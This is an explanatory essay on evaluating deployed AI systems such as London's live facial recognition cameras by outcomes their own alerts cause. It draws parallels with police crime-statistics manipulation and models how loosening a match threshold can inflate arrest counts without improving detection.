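# Evaluating deployed AI by outcomes the system itself causes

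## What does it mean for a system to cause the evidence it is judged by?

Organisations often judge an AI system in daily use by the events that follow from its outputs. A police force may judge a face-matching camera by arrests, and a benefits office may judge a fraud detector by penalties. Unlike answers in an exam with an answer key, the system's outputs help cause the events used to judge it. A change of settings can therefore improve the results without making the system better at its task.

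Live facial recognition is a good example because most of its steps leave a public record. Police set up cameras in a street, and software compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist of photographs of people the police are looking for. *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (Reuters, 2026) describes an operation that the Metropolitan Police, London's main force, ran in Victoria on a Monday in May 2026. Within an hour, the software alerted an officer in the control van to a possible match. Officers approached a man, questioned him briefly and let him go; the police later explained that the alert concerned court-imposed restrictions, not an arrest warrant. About half an hour later, after a second alert, two officers stopped a man, handcuffed him and waited with him for a van. The force announced six arrests in total from this operation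 and a simultaneous one in Tottenham, north London.

The Metropolitan Police's public log, *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), lists each street's deployment on 11 May, the date on Reuters' photograph. In Victoria an estimated 21,464 faces passed the cameras, the software produced three alerts, and officers made one arrest. In Tottenham there were 9,995 faces, nine alerts and five arrests.

### From score to arrest

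Five steps lead from a face in the crowd to a figure in a press release. *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026), a High Court judgment on whether the force's policy was lawful, describes the early ones. The software turns each face into a set of numbers, compares these with the numbers for every photograph on the watchlist, and computes a similarity score. If the score exceeds a pre-set threshold, the software issues an alert. In Victoria the threshold was 0.64. Lowering the threshold, also called loosening it, lets weaker resemblances trigger an alert.

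An alert is any output that marks a person, place or case for action, including outputs from fraud detectors and medical software. The action is whatever people or machines do because of the alert. In London, trained officers compare the two images, decide whether the match is plausible, and decide whether to approach the person. The counted outcome is the later event that somebody reports as success, which in this case is the arrest.

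People make choices throughout this chain. Someone sets the threshold, one officer decides whether to make a stop, another decides whether to make an arrest, and someone at headquarters decides which column of the log to announce. A correct match therefore does not always produce a counted outcome. The log classes all three Victoria alerts as true, which means the man whom officers let go was the person on the watchlist, but he did not add to the arrest total.

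A mistaken alert could also lead to an arrest. In February 2024, near London Bridge, the software matched Shaun Thompson, a community worker, with his brother, who was on the watchlist. Holgate and Farbey recount that the officers doubted the match but still questioned Thompson and made him prove his identity, then threatened him with arrest when he declined to give fingerprints. Lindsey Chiswick, who leads on the technology for the force, told Reuters that no false alert has ever ended in an arrest, but the threat suggests how one could. The yield on wrong targets, meaning the chance that acting on a mistaken alert still produces a counted outcome, can be above zero even when every officer behaves properly. One of the six arrests in May was of a man with a lock knife, which face-matching software cannot detect. If officers found the knife only because they had stopped him, they might equally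 have found one on a man the software had misidentified.

### The basic rates

Two rates describe how well the software sorts people at a given threshold. The true positive rate is the share of real targets who trigger an alert. The false positive rate is the share of other people who trigger one. Face-recognition testers call them the true positive identification rate (TPIR) and the false positive identification rate (FPIR). The College of Policing's *Terminology* (2022), part of the official guidance for forces in England and Wales, illustrates them with a system that correctly flags 9 of 10 people on a watchlist and wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 passers-by. If 10 people on the watchlist and 10,000 others walk down a street, those rates give the following results.

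| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the watchlist | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Not on the watchlist | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |
| Total | 19 | 9,991 | 10,010 |

The true positive rate is 9 out of 10, or 90%. The false positive rate is 10 out of 10,000, or 0.1%. Both look excellent, and yet more than half of the 19 alerts are wrong. The reason is the base rate, the share of real targets among everyone the system examines, which here is about 1 in 1,000. When targets are that rare, a tiny error rate applied to the huge remainder produces as many alerts as a high success rate applied to the few. OSAC, in *Framework for Implementing Passive Live Facial Recognition* (2024), makes the same point in its guidance for American forensic practice: even with a high-performing system, false alerts might outnumber correct ones. (London's cameras do much better than the College's example. The Metropolitan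 Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) gives ten false alerts in a year among more than three million faces.)

The hit rate, by contrast, is the number of counted outcomes divided by the number of actions taken. Suppose officers stop all 19 people. They arrest six of the nine who are on the watchlist, because the other three are under court orders and are obeying them. They also arrest one of the ten strangers, who has a knife. That makes seven arrests from 19 stops, a hit rate of 37%.

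Suppose the van is moved to a street where 100 people on the watchlist pass among the same 10,000 others, with the software, its threshold and everything else unchanged. The software produces 90 correct alerts and 10 mistaken ones. Officers arrest 60 of the 90 people correctly matched and one of the 10 wrongly matched, so the hit rate is 61%. The rate rose because the van moved. It would also have changed if the watchlist had held fewer people under court orders, or if officers had searched more of those they stopped.

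The hit rate doesn't use the "No alert" column, so it would be the same if fifty watchlist members had walked by unnoticed instead of one. The true positive rate can't be calculated without counting the people missed. Loosening the threshold moves people in both rows from the "No alert" column into the alerts, and how much this can raise the number of arrests depends partly on the yield on wrong targets.

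### How outputs shape the evidence

Self-generated evidence is evidence of success that exists only because the system's own outputs led to it. A rough way to spot it is to imagine that the system had been switched off that day and ask which facts would remain. A warrant issued last year would still exist. The arrest under it might or might not have happened some other week. Almost certainly, no one would have found the knife in a stranger's pocket. A single arrest total can reflect all three kinds of fact, and their proportions matter a good deal.

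In the simplest case, the system's action is itself counted as the outcome. For example, a benefits office might use software that flags suspicious claims and automatically sends those claimants penalty notices, then report the year's penalties as the amount of fraud found. If the software flagged 1,000 claims, the office would report 1,000 frauds and a hit rate of 100%. It would report the same figures if the software had picked claimants at random, because a penalty counts as fraud whether or not the claimant is guilty. Appeals could correct the total, but only if people file them and the office subtracts the successful ones. Statisticians use the term "incorporation bias" when a system's output helps determine the "true" answer.

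In other cases, the system affects only where people look for the truth, not the truth itself. For example, airport security staff open the bags that a scanner flags and let the others through. If they open 50 bags and find five knives, they learn how often flagged bags contain knives, but not how many knives the scanner missed. Passengers whose knives went unnoticed won't report them. The resulting error is usually called verification bias.

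London's cameras have this problem by design. According to Holgate and Farbey, when a face produces no alert, the software immediately deletes the numbers it computed from that face and blurs the person's image on the operators' screens. This protects the privacy of the thousands of people whom nobody is looking for, but it also means that when the software misses someone on the watchlist, it deletes the evidence of the miss. The log has columns for true and false alerts but none for missed people, and according to OSAC there is no way to count them in live use.

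An action can also change what happens next. Suppose a hospital's software warns that a patient is about to deteriorate, doctors treat the patient, and the patient recovers, so the warning looks wrong on paper. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) describes such tools, in intensive care and in policing, as meant to invalidate their own predictions. If the hospital scored the software by how many of its warnings came true, the score would fall each time a warning helped save a life.

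In the intensive-care example, self-generated evidence makes a beneficial use of a model look like a failure, but it can also make a harmful use look like a success. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) describes a hypothetical medical centre that uses a model's survival forecasts to decide who gets a therapy. The new policy leaves patients with fast-growing tumours worse off than before. Because the model had already forecast poor survival for these patients, the gap in survival between them and patients with slow-growing tumours widens, and the model still separates the two groups well. When the centre checks the forecasts against the outcomes, it finds a good match.

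Researchers call this last mechanism performative prediction. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) defines it as a situation in which making a prediction can change reality, including the part the model was trying to predict. The benefits office and airport examples don't depend on this mechanism, because a flag there changes the record of guilt without making anyone more or less guilty.

Several mechanisms can operate in the same place. In Victoria, the officers who responded to the alerts also made the arrest that was counted, and nobody could check the people who triggered no alert. According to the court's summary of the force's policy, the cameras may also help deter crime. If they do, and wanted people learn to keep away, the arrest count will fall even though the cameras are working.

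### The same software with an answer key

A test on labelled cases removes these problems by fixing the answers before the system runs. For its *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, used footage of 401 recruits walking past police cameras in London and Cardiff in 2022. The recruits came from the police cadets and from agencies for actors and extras. Each wore a numbered badge with a barcode for staff to scan, so the testers knew who had passed and how often, nearly 4,000 times in all. The laboratory then ran the software on the recorded video, and no officer stopped anybody because of the results. When the recruits' photographs were on the watchlist, every walk without a correct match was a miss, and when they were left out, every match to a recruit was a mistake.

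At a threshold of 55, on that vendor's scale, the software recognised the recruits on 89% of their walks. Lowering the threshold cannot improve every measure in such a test. When it was lowered from 60 to 45, the true positive rate rose from 87% to 94%, but the false positive rate, measured against an unusually large watchlist of 180,000 images, also rose, from 0.05% to 1.20%. The test results show the extra false matches alongside the extra correct ones, whereas a count of arrests alone would show only the gain.

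### Why organisations count arrests anyway

The labelled test needed hundreds of recruits, five days of filming and a laboratory. Measuring false alerts with volunteers alone would be even harder, because they are so rare that a tester needs thousands or tens of thousands of passes to see any. OSAC calls this approach very expensive and almost impracticable. Arrest data, however, is free to the evaluator, because officers have to record arrests whether or not anybody is evaluating a camera.

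Arrest counts are also easy to publish. The Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* (2026) cites 173 arrests in Croydon, south London, as a sign that the technology is effective, and Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* lists more than 120 arrests under strong operational outcomes. These counts are more than public relations. The stated purpose of the London cameras is to locate people on the watchlist, and arresting a man wanted by a court since 2015 fulfils that purpose. No laboratory figure can replace this evidence, because a camera that recognises 89% of wanted people is useless in a street where none of them walk.

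On 21 August 2026 the Metropolitan Police ran its facial recognition cameras in Shoreditch, east London, for more than three hours. Its log records about 2,953 faces, no alerts and no arrests. Perhaps nobody on the watchlist of 18,231 passed the cameras that day. Or perhaps somebody did and the software missed them, in which case it deleted their data at once. The log entry would be the same either way, so it can't show which happened.

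## How have police forces inflated their own statistics?

Long before they had face-matching cameras, police forces compiled the figures that politicians and newspapers used to judge them. In the 1970s, the American psychologist Donald Campbell, who studied how governments evaluate their own programmes, argued that the more people use a number to make decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it is supposed to track. Social scientists now call this Campbell's law.

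Campbell noted that people trusted Chicago's census more than its vote counts, even though the vote counts had elaborate precautions and the census had very few. He thought they were right, because jobs, money and power depended on the votes. Until recently, nobody had used the census for political decisions, so nobody had much reason to falsify it.

Goodhart's law is closely related to Campbell's. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once a government tries to use it for control. In the popular version, a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. That can happen without any cheating, but Campbell's examples mostly involve somebody who cheats or at least ignores cheating. Some of the clearest examples come from police forces.

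### The clearance rate

The clearance rate is the share of recorded crimes that the police have solved. Campbell took this example from the sociologist Jerome Skolnick, who studied American detectives at work in the 1960s and found several ways they could raise the rate without solving more crimes.

Suppose residents report 100 burglaries and detectives solve 20 of them, a clearance rate of 20%. If officers never record 20 of the unsolved complaints, the rate rises to 20 out of 80, or 25%. If a burglar caught in the act then confesses to 20 of the remaining unsolved cases in return for a lighter sentence, the rate rises to 40 out of 80, or 50%, even though the police have caught nobody new.

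Skolnick found bargains of this kind, in which a burglar could get a lighter sentence by admitting to more unsolved burglaries. He also believed many of these burglars were confessing to crimes they had not committed. If he was right, the bargains distorted the statistics and also left the real culprits free, with no detective looking for them.

Police can raise the rate by leaving out complaints, which hides bad events, or by offering lighter sentences in exchange for confessions, which manufactures successes. The second method is the closer parallel to an AI system that issues alerts, because an organisation that reports arrests or penalties can add to its count of successes and seldom publishes a count of failures that it would want to shrink.

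### Hiding crimes in New York, England and Wales

In the early 1990s the New York City Police Department introduced CompStat, a management system based on crime figures. Chiefs collected up-to-date figures, used them to decide where to send officers, and held local commanders to account for the results. Many other forces copied it. Washington's police began adopting parts of it in 2002, according to the D.C. Office of the Inspector General's *The Metropolitan Police Department’s Crime Data Reporting Processes and Data Reliability Controls* (2026).

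A commander whose crime figures rise can lower them by changing how crimes are recorded, without reducing crime. An officer can record a robbery as lost property, or undervalue stolen goods so that the theft counts as minor. The criminologists John Eterno, a retired New York police captain, and Eli Silverman surveyed retired managers from the city's police force. Those who had worked under CompStat reported more pressure to downgrade crimes than their predecessors did, and many knew of reports that colleagues had improperly changed. Retired managers can speak freely, but they may hold grudges, and their memories can't show how many crimes were misrecorded.

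Better evidence came from Adrian Schoolcraft, a Brooklyn police officer who secretly recorded supervisors at his station discouraging officers from taking crime reports and demanding more street stops and summonses. This pressure hid crimes that made the precinct look bad and generated activity that made it look busy.

After whistleblowers came forward, the New York Police Department commissioned an outside review. Two former federal prosecutors, David Kelley and Sharon McCarthy, completed it in April 2013. They thought misclassification might have an appreciable effect on some of the city's reported crime rates, and they recommended stronger internal checks. Neither they nor most of the department's critics concluded that New York's long fall in crime was invented, though the figures could still have exaggerated it.

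In England and Wales, the main problem was crimes that officers never recorded. An early warning was that police figures were falling faster than estimates from the national survey that asks people whether they have been victims of crime. In 2013 James Patrick, a serving constable in London, told a parliamentary committee that officers were keeping crimes out of the records. Early in 2014 the statistics regulator withdrew the "National Statistics" label, its mark of quality, from police-recorded crime. Later that year the police inspectorate compared the crimes victims had reported with those forces had recorded and found a serious shortfall, including in violent and sexual offences.

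Both checks used information from outside the crime records. Campbell had noted that unrecorded complaints are hard to detect without an independent record of them. An auditor who checked only the recorded crimes could have found every entry correct and still missed the problem.

### Washington's dispute over motive

Washington, DC, is the most recent case, and it is still disputed. *Getting the Crime Rate Down* (1974), a study of earlier political pressure on crime reporting there, explains why the police come under such pressure. Attacking root causes such as poverty takes years, so a government that wants quick results turns to the police and the courts. President Nixon's government wanted quick results, and in Campbell's reading of the research, the main effect of its crackdown was to corrupt the crime figures, because officers left out some crimes and recorded others as less serious.

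In July 2025 local television reported that Washington's Metropolitan Police Department had suspended a commander accused of changing crime statistics. The next month President Trump took temporary control of the department, alleging that police officials had manipulated the figures to make the city look safer. Several inquiries followed, some by people with an obvious interest in the result.

The House Oversight Committee's *Leadership Breakdown* (2025) draws on interviews that the committee's Republican staff held with eight district commanders, including the suspended one. The department publishes a daily count of nine serious offences, which includes assault with a dangerous weapon but not "endangerment with a firearm", a newer offence for reckless shooting that hits nobody. Reclassifying an assault as endangerment therefore removes it from the count. An anonymous commander described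 reporting a shooting with no injuries as an assault. A superior spoke to someone more senior, then called back and said it sounded like endangerment. The commander asked, "are you asking me or telling me", and learned that it was an order.

Another commander noticed that calls about burglaries were appearing in the daily summary as "unlawful entry and a theft." In one typical report, a resident had come home to find the door open and the television gone. Both labels were technically true, but the public count does not include unlawful entry, so the district's burglary total could fall even if just as many burglaries took place.

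Commanders told the House Oversight Committee that the chief, Pamela Smith, required officials to tell her about these cases before anyone entered a classification. She also held five crime briefings a week, two of them in person, while earlier chiefs had held one. After about 13 robberies in a single night, one commander had to stand up first and explain how they had happened. "I did feel like I did the robberies," the commander said. Others testified that they could lose their posts over bad numbers.

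Five days later, the House Oversight Committee's Democratic staff published a rebuttal based on the same interviews, *Exposing the False Claims Justifying the Trump Administration's Attacks* (2025). In it, one commander denies feeling any pressure to downgrade offences, and another points out that a commander who hides crimes risks losing officers to other districts. Several commanders considered the daily count accurate. They also defended reclassification as ordinary police work, because witnesses lie or change their stories and later video can contradict the first report.

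The House Oversight Committee Democrats also challenged the best-known example. According to one commander, most cases now filed as endangerment would once have counted as unlawful discharge of a weapon, a lesser offence. By that account, the new label if anything made the records look more serious. The Democrats cited a leaked draft from federal prosecutors who had reviewed police reports. The prosecutors found ten aggravated assaults that should have been filed as assault with a dangerous weapon. They also found six cases wrongly filed as endangerment, but none of those belonged under assault with a dangerous weapon. These numbers are small for a large city, although they cover only two of the disputed labels.

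The prosecutors took a harsher view overall. FOX 5 DC's *MPD crime data reportedly skewed amid 'culture of coercive fear'* describes a draft in which they judged the statistics likely to be inaccurate, partly because of deliberate downgrading, and in which witnesses said the practice went back years. Jeanine Pirro, the US Attorney in charge, announced that "a significant number" of misclassified reports had made crime look lower than it was, but she brought no criminal charges. WTOP's *Bowser slams ‘politically motivated’ House committee report on DC crime data* (2025) reports that Mayor Muriel Bowser objected to the congressional findings and argued that hospital visits for firearm injuries confirmed the fall in crime.

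The department's own investigators finished their work in the spring of 2026. In a letter that April demanding their file, the House Oversight Committee (2026) noted that the investigators had substantiated claims against people in leadership positions. Reporters at the news outlet NOTUS later saw a copy of the 554-page file. Their article, *Inspection Finds ‘Systemic Breakdown’ in D.C Police’s Crime Reporting*, describes proposals to dismiss 13 senior officials. Some of the accused had allegedly pressed officers to file violent assaults, robberies and thefts as lesser offences, and others had allegedly edited reports, on instructions or on their own initiative. The investigators did not find that Smith had personally ordered anyone to misclassify a crime, and she has repeatedly denied manipulating the statistics.

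This makes it hard to maintain the Democrats' strongest claim, that nobody intentionally downgraded offences, though the disciplinary cases are unfinished. It doesn't show that crime was rising. Homicides, which are very hard to hide, have fallen every year since 2023, and one of the commanders most critical of Smith also testified that crime was well below its 2023 level. Most likely, crime fell and some officials exaggerated the fall. It's unclear by how much, because homicides and gunshot wounds show the direction of serious violence but not how many burglaries were downgraded to unlawful entries.

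Washington's police supply most of the data behind the FBI's figures, so the decline in those figures, which Democrats cite, is not fully independent evidence. A crime that officers never record will be missing from both sets. The FBI does use its own definitions of offences, which should limit the effect of relabelling under local law. The two totals can also differ without any manipulation. In 2025 the department counted 126 homicides and the FBI's system counted 116, and the D.C. Office of the Inspector General considers each number correct under the rules used to produce it.

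### How the records made hiding easy

People under pressure to improve crime figures may falsify reports without an order from their chief if they can also change the records unnoticed. Until about 2013, Washington's police department had a review unit, outside the patrol hierarchy, that compared the events described in each report with the offence recorded and could send the report back if they didn't match. The department closed the unit during a change of computer systems and did not replace it. That left the checking to district commanders and their teams, whose own performance was judged by the numbers.

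The D.C. Office of the Inspector General also found that authorised users of the newer records system could change the offence in an approved report without a second approval. The system did not notify the officer who had written the report or that officer's supervisor. It logged every edit, but nobody was assigned to read the logs. Officers could also submit reports with no description. In a sample of 107 reports that supervisors had rejected, 66 had blank or inadequate descriptions or lacked other required information. If a supervisor approved a report with a blank description, an auditor would have nothing to compare with the recorded offence.

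In August 2025, a police supervisor told staff to record three emergency calls under a single case number, believing they concerned the same event. A dispatcher from another agency asked for clarification, and the calls turned out to be about three separate burglaries near one another. Nobody has suggested that the supervisor was cheating, but the mistake would have left the burglary count two short if the dispatcher hadn't asked. Only someone with access to the original calls could have noticed it.

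The inspectors did not test whether the published crime figures were accurate. Newsday (2026) correctly observed that their report did not indicate fraud or intent, but this does not clear anyone, because the inspectors had deliberately left individual incidents to the other investigations. The inspectors advised the department to compare emergency calls with the crime reports that follow. The department accepted all their other advice but declined to do this, arguing that call handlers are not trained in the city's criminal code and that their first descriptions will naturally differ from an officer's findings. That is a good reason not to treat every difference as an error, but a weak reason not to look for calls that have no report at all.

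### Choosing easy cases

A force can also improve its results by choosing which cases to pursue, even if all its records are accurate. From 2002 to 2008 the government in England and Wales set a target for the number of "offences brought to justice". Convictions, cautions, on-the-spot penalty notices and formal warnings for possessing cannabis all counted towards it. Each offence added one to the total, however serious it was.

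Suppose a burglary takes 40 hours to investigate and has a one in four chance of ending in a conviction, while a cannabis warning takes one hour and almost always succeeds. If a conviction and a warning each count as one toward the target, a team can expect to add 0.25 to its total by spending 40 hours on burglary, or about 40 by spending them on cannabis. Even hardworking, honest officers can see that cannabis warnings are the easier way to meet the target.

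Police forces behaved much as one would expect from this arithmetic. Out-of-court penalties accounted for most of the growth in the total, and police drew more children into the justice system for playground fights and similar trouble that teachers or parents had once handled. This was visible in the official figures once people broke down the total. When the government changed its targets to emphasise serious crime, the number of children receiving a first caution or conviction fell.

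Campbell had described the same behaviour in an employment office. When managers rated staff by how many people they placed in jobs, staff concentrated on the applicants easiest to place and neglected those who most needed help. Evaluators call this creaming. It is harder to condemn than a false report, since the easy applicants did need jobs and the cannabis was illegal. The harm comes from the work left undone, which the statistics don't record.

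### Declaring cases solved

Britain has a practice similar to the bargaining with burglars that Skolnick described. An offender can ask a court to take further offences into consideration at sentencing, and the police may then count those offences as solved. When the admissions are true, victims learn who robbed them and the offender can leave prison with a clean slate. But in 1986 Ron Walker, a constable in Kent, reported colleagues for persuading prisoners to admit to crimes they had not committed. A prisoner who expects no extra punishment has little to lose by agreeing, and the detective can record another solved case after just a conversation.

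American forces can also inflate their clearance rates with cases that did not end in an arrest. FBI rules let them clear a case "by exceptional means" when they have identified a suspect, know where the suspect is and have enough evidence for an arrest, but something outside their control prevents one, such as the suspect's death or the victim's refusal to cooperate. The clearance rate combines these cases with those that ended in an arrest.

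In 2018 journalists at ProPublica, Newsy and Reveal obtained records from dozens of American police forces and separated the rape cases cleared by arrest from those cleared by exceptional means. Many forces had cleared more cases by exceptional means than by arrest. Some of those closures will have been proper, since rape victims do sometimes withdraw from an investigation. But a reader who saw only a high clearance rate would naturally have assumed that the police were arresting rapists. By splitting the total, the journalists could show that the rate was misleading without proving that any single record was false.

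In each of these practices, the people who want a success also decide whether one has occurred. Police can use a confession or a closure code to count an open case as solved, with no trial to test the claim. The benefits office does something very similar when it counts its own penalty notices as proven fraud.

### Inventing activity

The crudest technique is to report work that never happened. Police in Victoria, Australia, had to carry out large numbers of roadside breath tests for alcohol. In 2018 the force admitted that officers had faked many of them by blowing into the devices themselves or covering the air hole with a finger. The fake tests came out negative, so no motorist was harmed and none complained.

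The breath-testing devices stored the time of every test, and this data exposed the officers. Analysts found long runs of tests recorded faster than an officer could have stopped and tested real drivers. In Ireland, the police computer held far more breath tests than the devices had recorded, and in 2017 the force had to admit it. Some of the Irish excess came from muddled record-keeping and guesswork, but some of the tests had plainly never taken place.

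Fake tests distort the hit rate as well as the number of tests. Suppose officers carry out 1,000 real tests and find 10 drunk drivers, a hit rate of 1%. If they then add 250 fake tests, all negative, the number of tests rises by a quarter and the hit rate falls to 0.8%. A minister could wrongly conclude from the number of tests that the force is busier, or from the hit rate that drink-driving has declined.

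In Campbell's grimmest example, which was military, the events manufactured to raise the statistic actually happened. American commanders introduced the "body count" during the Vietnam War because nobody could verify or believe the earlier estimates of enemy casualties. It included only bodies left on the battlefield, so it looked cautious. Then officers began to rate individual units by it, which gave soldiers a reason to kill more people. In a guerrilla war, where people of any age or sex might be fighters, a dead villager could be counted as a dead enemy. Campbell believed this pressure contributed to the massacre of civilians at My Lai.

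The body count was designed to prevent exaggeration, and an inspector could have checked every corpse without finding a false entry. The flaw was that killing the wrong person also raised the count. Stopping the wrong person in a London street is much less serious, but an arrest total can hide it in the same way.

### From police techniques to system settings

Each technique has a rough counterpart in the choices people make when running an AI system. The table uses a face-matching camera as its example, but a fraud detector would also work.

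| Police technique | Nearest setting | What it could look like with a face-matching camera |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving out or downgrading crimes | Record-keeping | Officers log every stop that ends in an arrest and skip some that don't |
| Choosing easy cases | Watchlist | Staff list people who are easy to find and certain to be arrested |
| Declaring cases solved | Outcome definition | The force counts any arrest after an alert as a success, whatever the reason for it |
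| Inventing activity | Threshold | Staff lower the threshold, which produces more alerts and more stops |

The earlier example of a street with 19 alerts shows how much the first three choices can change the hit rate. The 19 stops led to seven arrests, including that of a stranger with a knife, so the hit rate was 37%. If officers had failed to log six of the fruitless stops, the rate would have been 7 out of 13, or 54%. If the watchlist had left out the three people who were obeying their court orders, the rate would have been 7 out of 16, or 44%, though checking on such people may be more useful than some of the arrests.

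The definition of success changes the rate just as much, again with no change in how the software performs. The rate is 6 out of 19, or 32%, if the force counts only arrests of people on the watchlist, and 10 out of 19, or 53%, if it counts every "positive outcome", including the three people who were obeying their orders.

The match between inventing activity and lowering the threshold is the loosest of the four, because only inventing activity involves a lie. An officer who blows into the breath-test device leaves records that don't match. Lowering the threshold leads to real alerts and real stops, and some of the people stopped do have knives. An auditor who compared the camera's log with the arrest records, as the Irish investigators compared the devices with the police computer, would find no discrepancy.

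Motive is also harder to judge. Once everyone agrees that a crime was a burglary, relabelling it serves only to change a number. Lowering the threshold has a legitimate purpose, because it catches more of the people the police are looking for, as it did in the National Physical Laboratory's test. A force searching for a dangerous fugitive might sensibly accept the extra false alerts, but an official who only wanted more arrests could give the same explanation.

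The police scandals also depended on many people. Sergeants had to change labels and constables had to fake tests, night after night, and some serving officers objected, including Schoolcraft, Patrick and Walker. With an AI system, a single technician can change the alert threshold in a few seconds. This affects every later alert without requiring a colleague to do anything improper, and officers on the street will notice only that they are busier.

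Software should be easier to check than a sergeant's judgement in one respect, because a force can record the threshold it used and a tester can run the same footage again at a different setting, if the footage still exists. The Metropolitan Police already publish the threshold for each deployment in London. The people whom the software misses are harder to find. Washington's three burglaries came to light because the victims had telephoned for help, so a dispatcher could compare three calls with one case number. A wanted man has no reason to call the police when a camera fails to recognise him.

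## How far can loosening the threshold raise the measure?

The effect of a lower threshold on an arrest total depends mainly on how often mistaken alerts lead to arrests. If they never do, lowering the threshold can raise the total only modestly. If one in twenty does, lowering it to the limit, where the police stop everyone in the street, can raise the total more than a hundredfold.

### Building the count

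Suppose N people walk past a camera and a fraction π of them, the base rate, are on the watchlist. At a threshold t, the software issues alerts for a fraction TPR(t) of those people, the true positive rate. Officers act on a fraction a of these alerts, and a fraction s₁ of those actions end in an arrest. The expected number of arrests of people on the watchlist is therefore N · π · TPR(t) · a · s₁.

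Everyone else passes through the same steps. There are N · (1 − π) of them, and the software wrongly issues alerts for a share FPR(t), the false positive rate. Officers act on the same share a of these alerts, and a share s₀ of the actions end in an arrest. This s₀ is the yield on wrong targets. Adding the two groups gives the total count, C(t):

C(t) = N · a · [π · TPR(t) · s₁ + (1 − π) · FPR(t) · s₀]

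Lowering the threshold can't reduce either rate, because any face that scored above the old threshold also scores above the new one. The count can't fall either if officers keep acting on the same share of alerts.

In this example, 100,000 people pass by, 100 of them are on the watchlist, and officers act on every alert. Half of the stops of people on the watchlist end in an arrest (s₁ = 0.5), as do 5% of the stops of other people (s₀ = 0.05).

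The figure for real targets is close to London's. The Metropolitan Police log lists 21 deployments in January 2026, which produced 200 alerts. Two of the alerts were confirmed mistakes, and officers made 112 arrests.

The yield on wrong targets is harder to estimate. The nearest public figure comes from "section 60" searches, in which police in England and Wales may search anyone in a given area without suspecting them of anything. According to the Home Office's *Police powers and procedures* (2025), officers carried out 5,572 of these searches in the year to March 2025, and 3.6% led to an arrest. But police use this power where they expect violence, and they always search the person, whereas an officer responding to a mistaken alert might only ask for identification. Both differences suggest 5% is high for a camera in an ordinary shopping street.

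The Metropolitan Police reported ten false alerts in a year, none of which led to an arrest. This is reassuring but weak evidence, because even if 5% of false alerts led to arrests, there would be a 60% chance of seeing none in ten alerts.

### A tight setting and a loose one

The table compares two thresholds and the extreme case in which the software issues an alert for every face. The fractions are averages over many such crowds.

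| | Tight | Loose | Alert on everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 70% | 90% | 100% |
| False positive rate | 0.01% | 1% | 100% |
| Correct alerts | 70 | 90 | 100 |
| Mistaken alerts | 10 | 999 | 99,900 |
| Arrests after correct alerts | 35 | 45 | 50 |
| Arrests after mistaken alerts | 0.5 | 50 | 4,995 |
| Total arrests | 35.5 | 95 | 5,045 |
| Hit rate | 44% | 9% | 5% |

A false positive rate of 1% is plausible for a loose setting. The National Physical Laboratory measured a slightly higher rate, although it used an unusually large watchlist.

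Moving from the tight threshold to the loose one multiplies arrests by 2.7 but raises the number of people correctly identified by only 29%, from 70 to 90. A force could accurately report the increase in arrests, even though 49 of the 59 additional arrests follow mistaken alerts.

The marginal hit rate is the hit rate among only the extra alerts. Here the looser threshold adds 1,009 alerts and 59 arrests, so the marginal hit rate is about 6%. In the last column, where officers stop everybody, they arrest 5%, so the added alerts are barely more useful than stopping people at random.

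In the example, a stop has at least a 5% chance of producing an arrest, however weak the resemblance. Loosening the threshold therefore keeps raising the total number of arrests long after the software has stopped contributing anything.

### The ceiling

If mistaken alerts never lead to arrests, s₀ is zero and the second half of the formula disappears. The count is then proportional to the true positive rate, which can't exceed 100%. Loosening the threshold can therefore multiply the count by at most 1/TPR, where TPR is the rate at the original setting. A system that catches 70% of its targets can increase its count by a factor of at most 1/0.7, or about 1.43, which in the example means going from 35 arrests to 50. A system that catches 95% can increase its count by only about 5%.

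If s₀ is above zero, the limit depends on everyone the police could stop. Setting both rates to 100% gives a limit of N · a · [π · s₁ + (1 − π) · s₀]. When targets are rare, nearly all of that comes from the second term, which doesn't depend on how good the software is. The next table uses the same crowd and settings and changes only the yield on wrong targets.

| Yield on wrong targets | Arrests, tight | Arrests, loose | Increase | Ceiling |
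|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 35.0 | 45.0 | 1.3 times | 50 |
| 1% | 35.1 | 55.0 | 1.6 times | 1,049 |
| 5% | 35.5 | 95.0 | 2.7 times | 5,045 |
| 15% | 36.5 | 194.9 | 5.3 times | 15,035 |

At the tight setting, the four totals are almost the same. Someone who saw only the arrests from a well-run, cautious system could not tell whether the yield on wrong targets was zero or 15%, so they could not predict the effect of changing the threshold.

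The base rate matters as much as the yield. Loosening the threshold inflates the arrest count most when few people in the crowd are on the watchlist. At a yield of 5%, with 1,000 such people in the crowd instead of 100, the same loosening raises arrests from about 350 to 500, a factor of 1.4. With only ten, it raises them from 4 to 54, a factor of nearly 14.

Human checks can reduce the effect. The formula uses one value of a for all alerts, but London's officers compare the two photographs before they approach anyone. If officers dismissed four in five mistaken alerts and no correct ones, the arrests would match the 1% row of the table, because cutting wrongful stops by 80% removes as many arrests as cutting the yield by 80%. However, officers who reliably reject mistakes when they see ten of them might not do so when they see a thousand.

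In January 2026, the London police's cameras scanned roughly 307,000 faces. If the force had lowered the threshold until the software wrongly flagged 1 person in 1,000, officers would have received about 307 mistaken alerts. If 3.6% of those had led to an arrest, as with section 60 searches, they would have added 11 arrests to the 112. To double the total through mistaken alerts alone, the software would have had to wrongly flag about 1 person in 100. Officers would then have faced more than 3,000 mistaken alerts across 21 deployments, or roughly one every two minutes.

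So London's police could not inflate their arrests much without changing the threshold so drastically that everyone in the van would notice. There is also no sign that they tried. The log lists the same threshold, 0.64, for every deployment from January to early September 2026, so changes in the number of arrests over those months must have other causes, such as different crowds or the watchlist, which grew by about a tenth.

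### When every alert counts as a success

The benefits office that counts its own penalty notices as frauds has no such protection. In the formula, a, s₁ and s₀ all equal 1, so the count equals the number of alerts. With 100,000 claims, 100 of them fraudulent, the tight setting would give a count of 80, the loose one 1,089, and the loosest possible setting 100,000.

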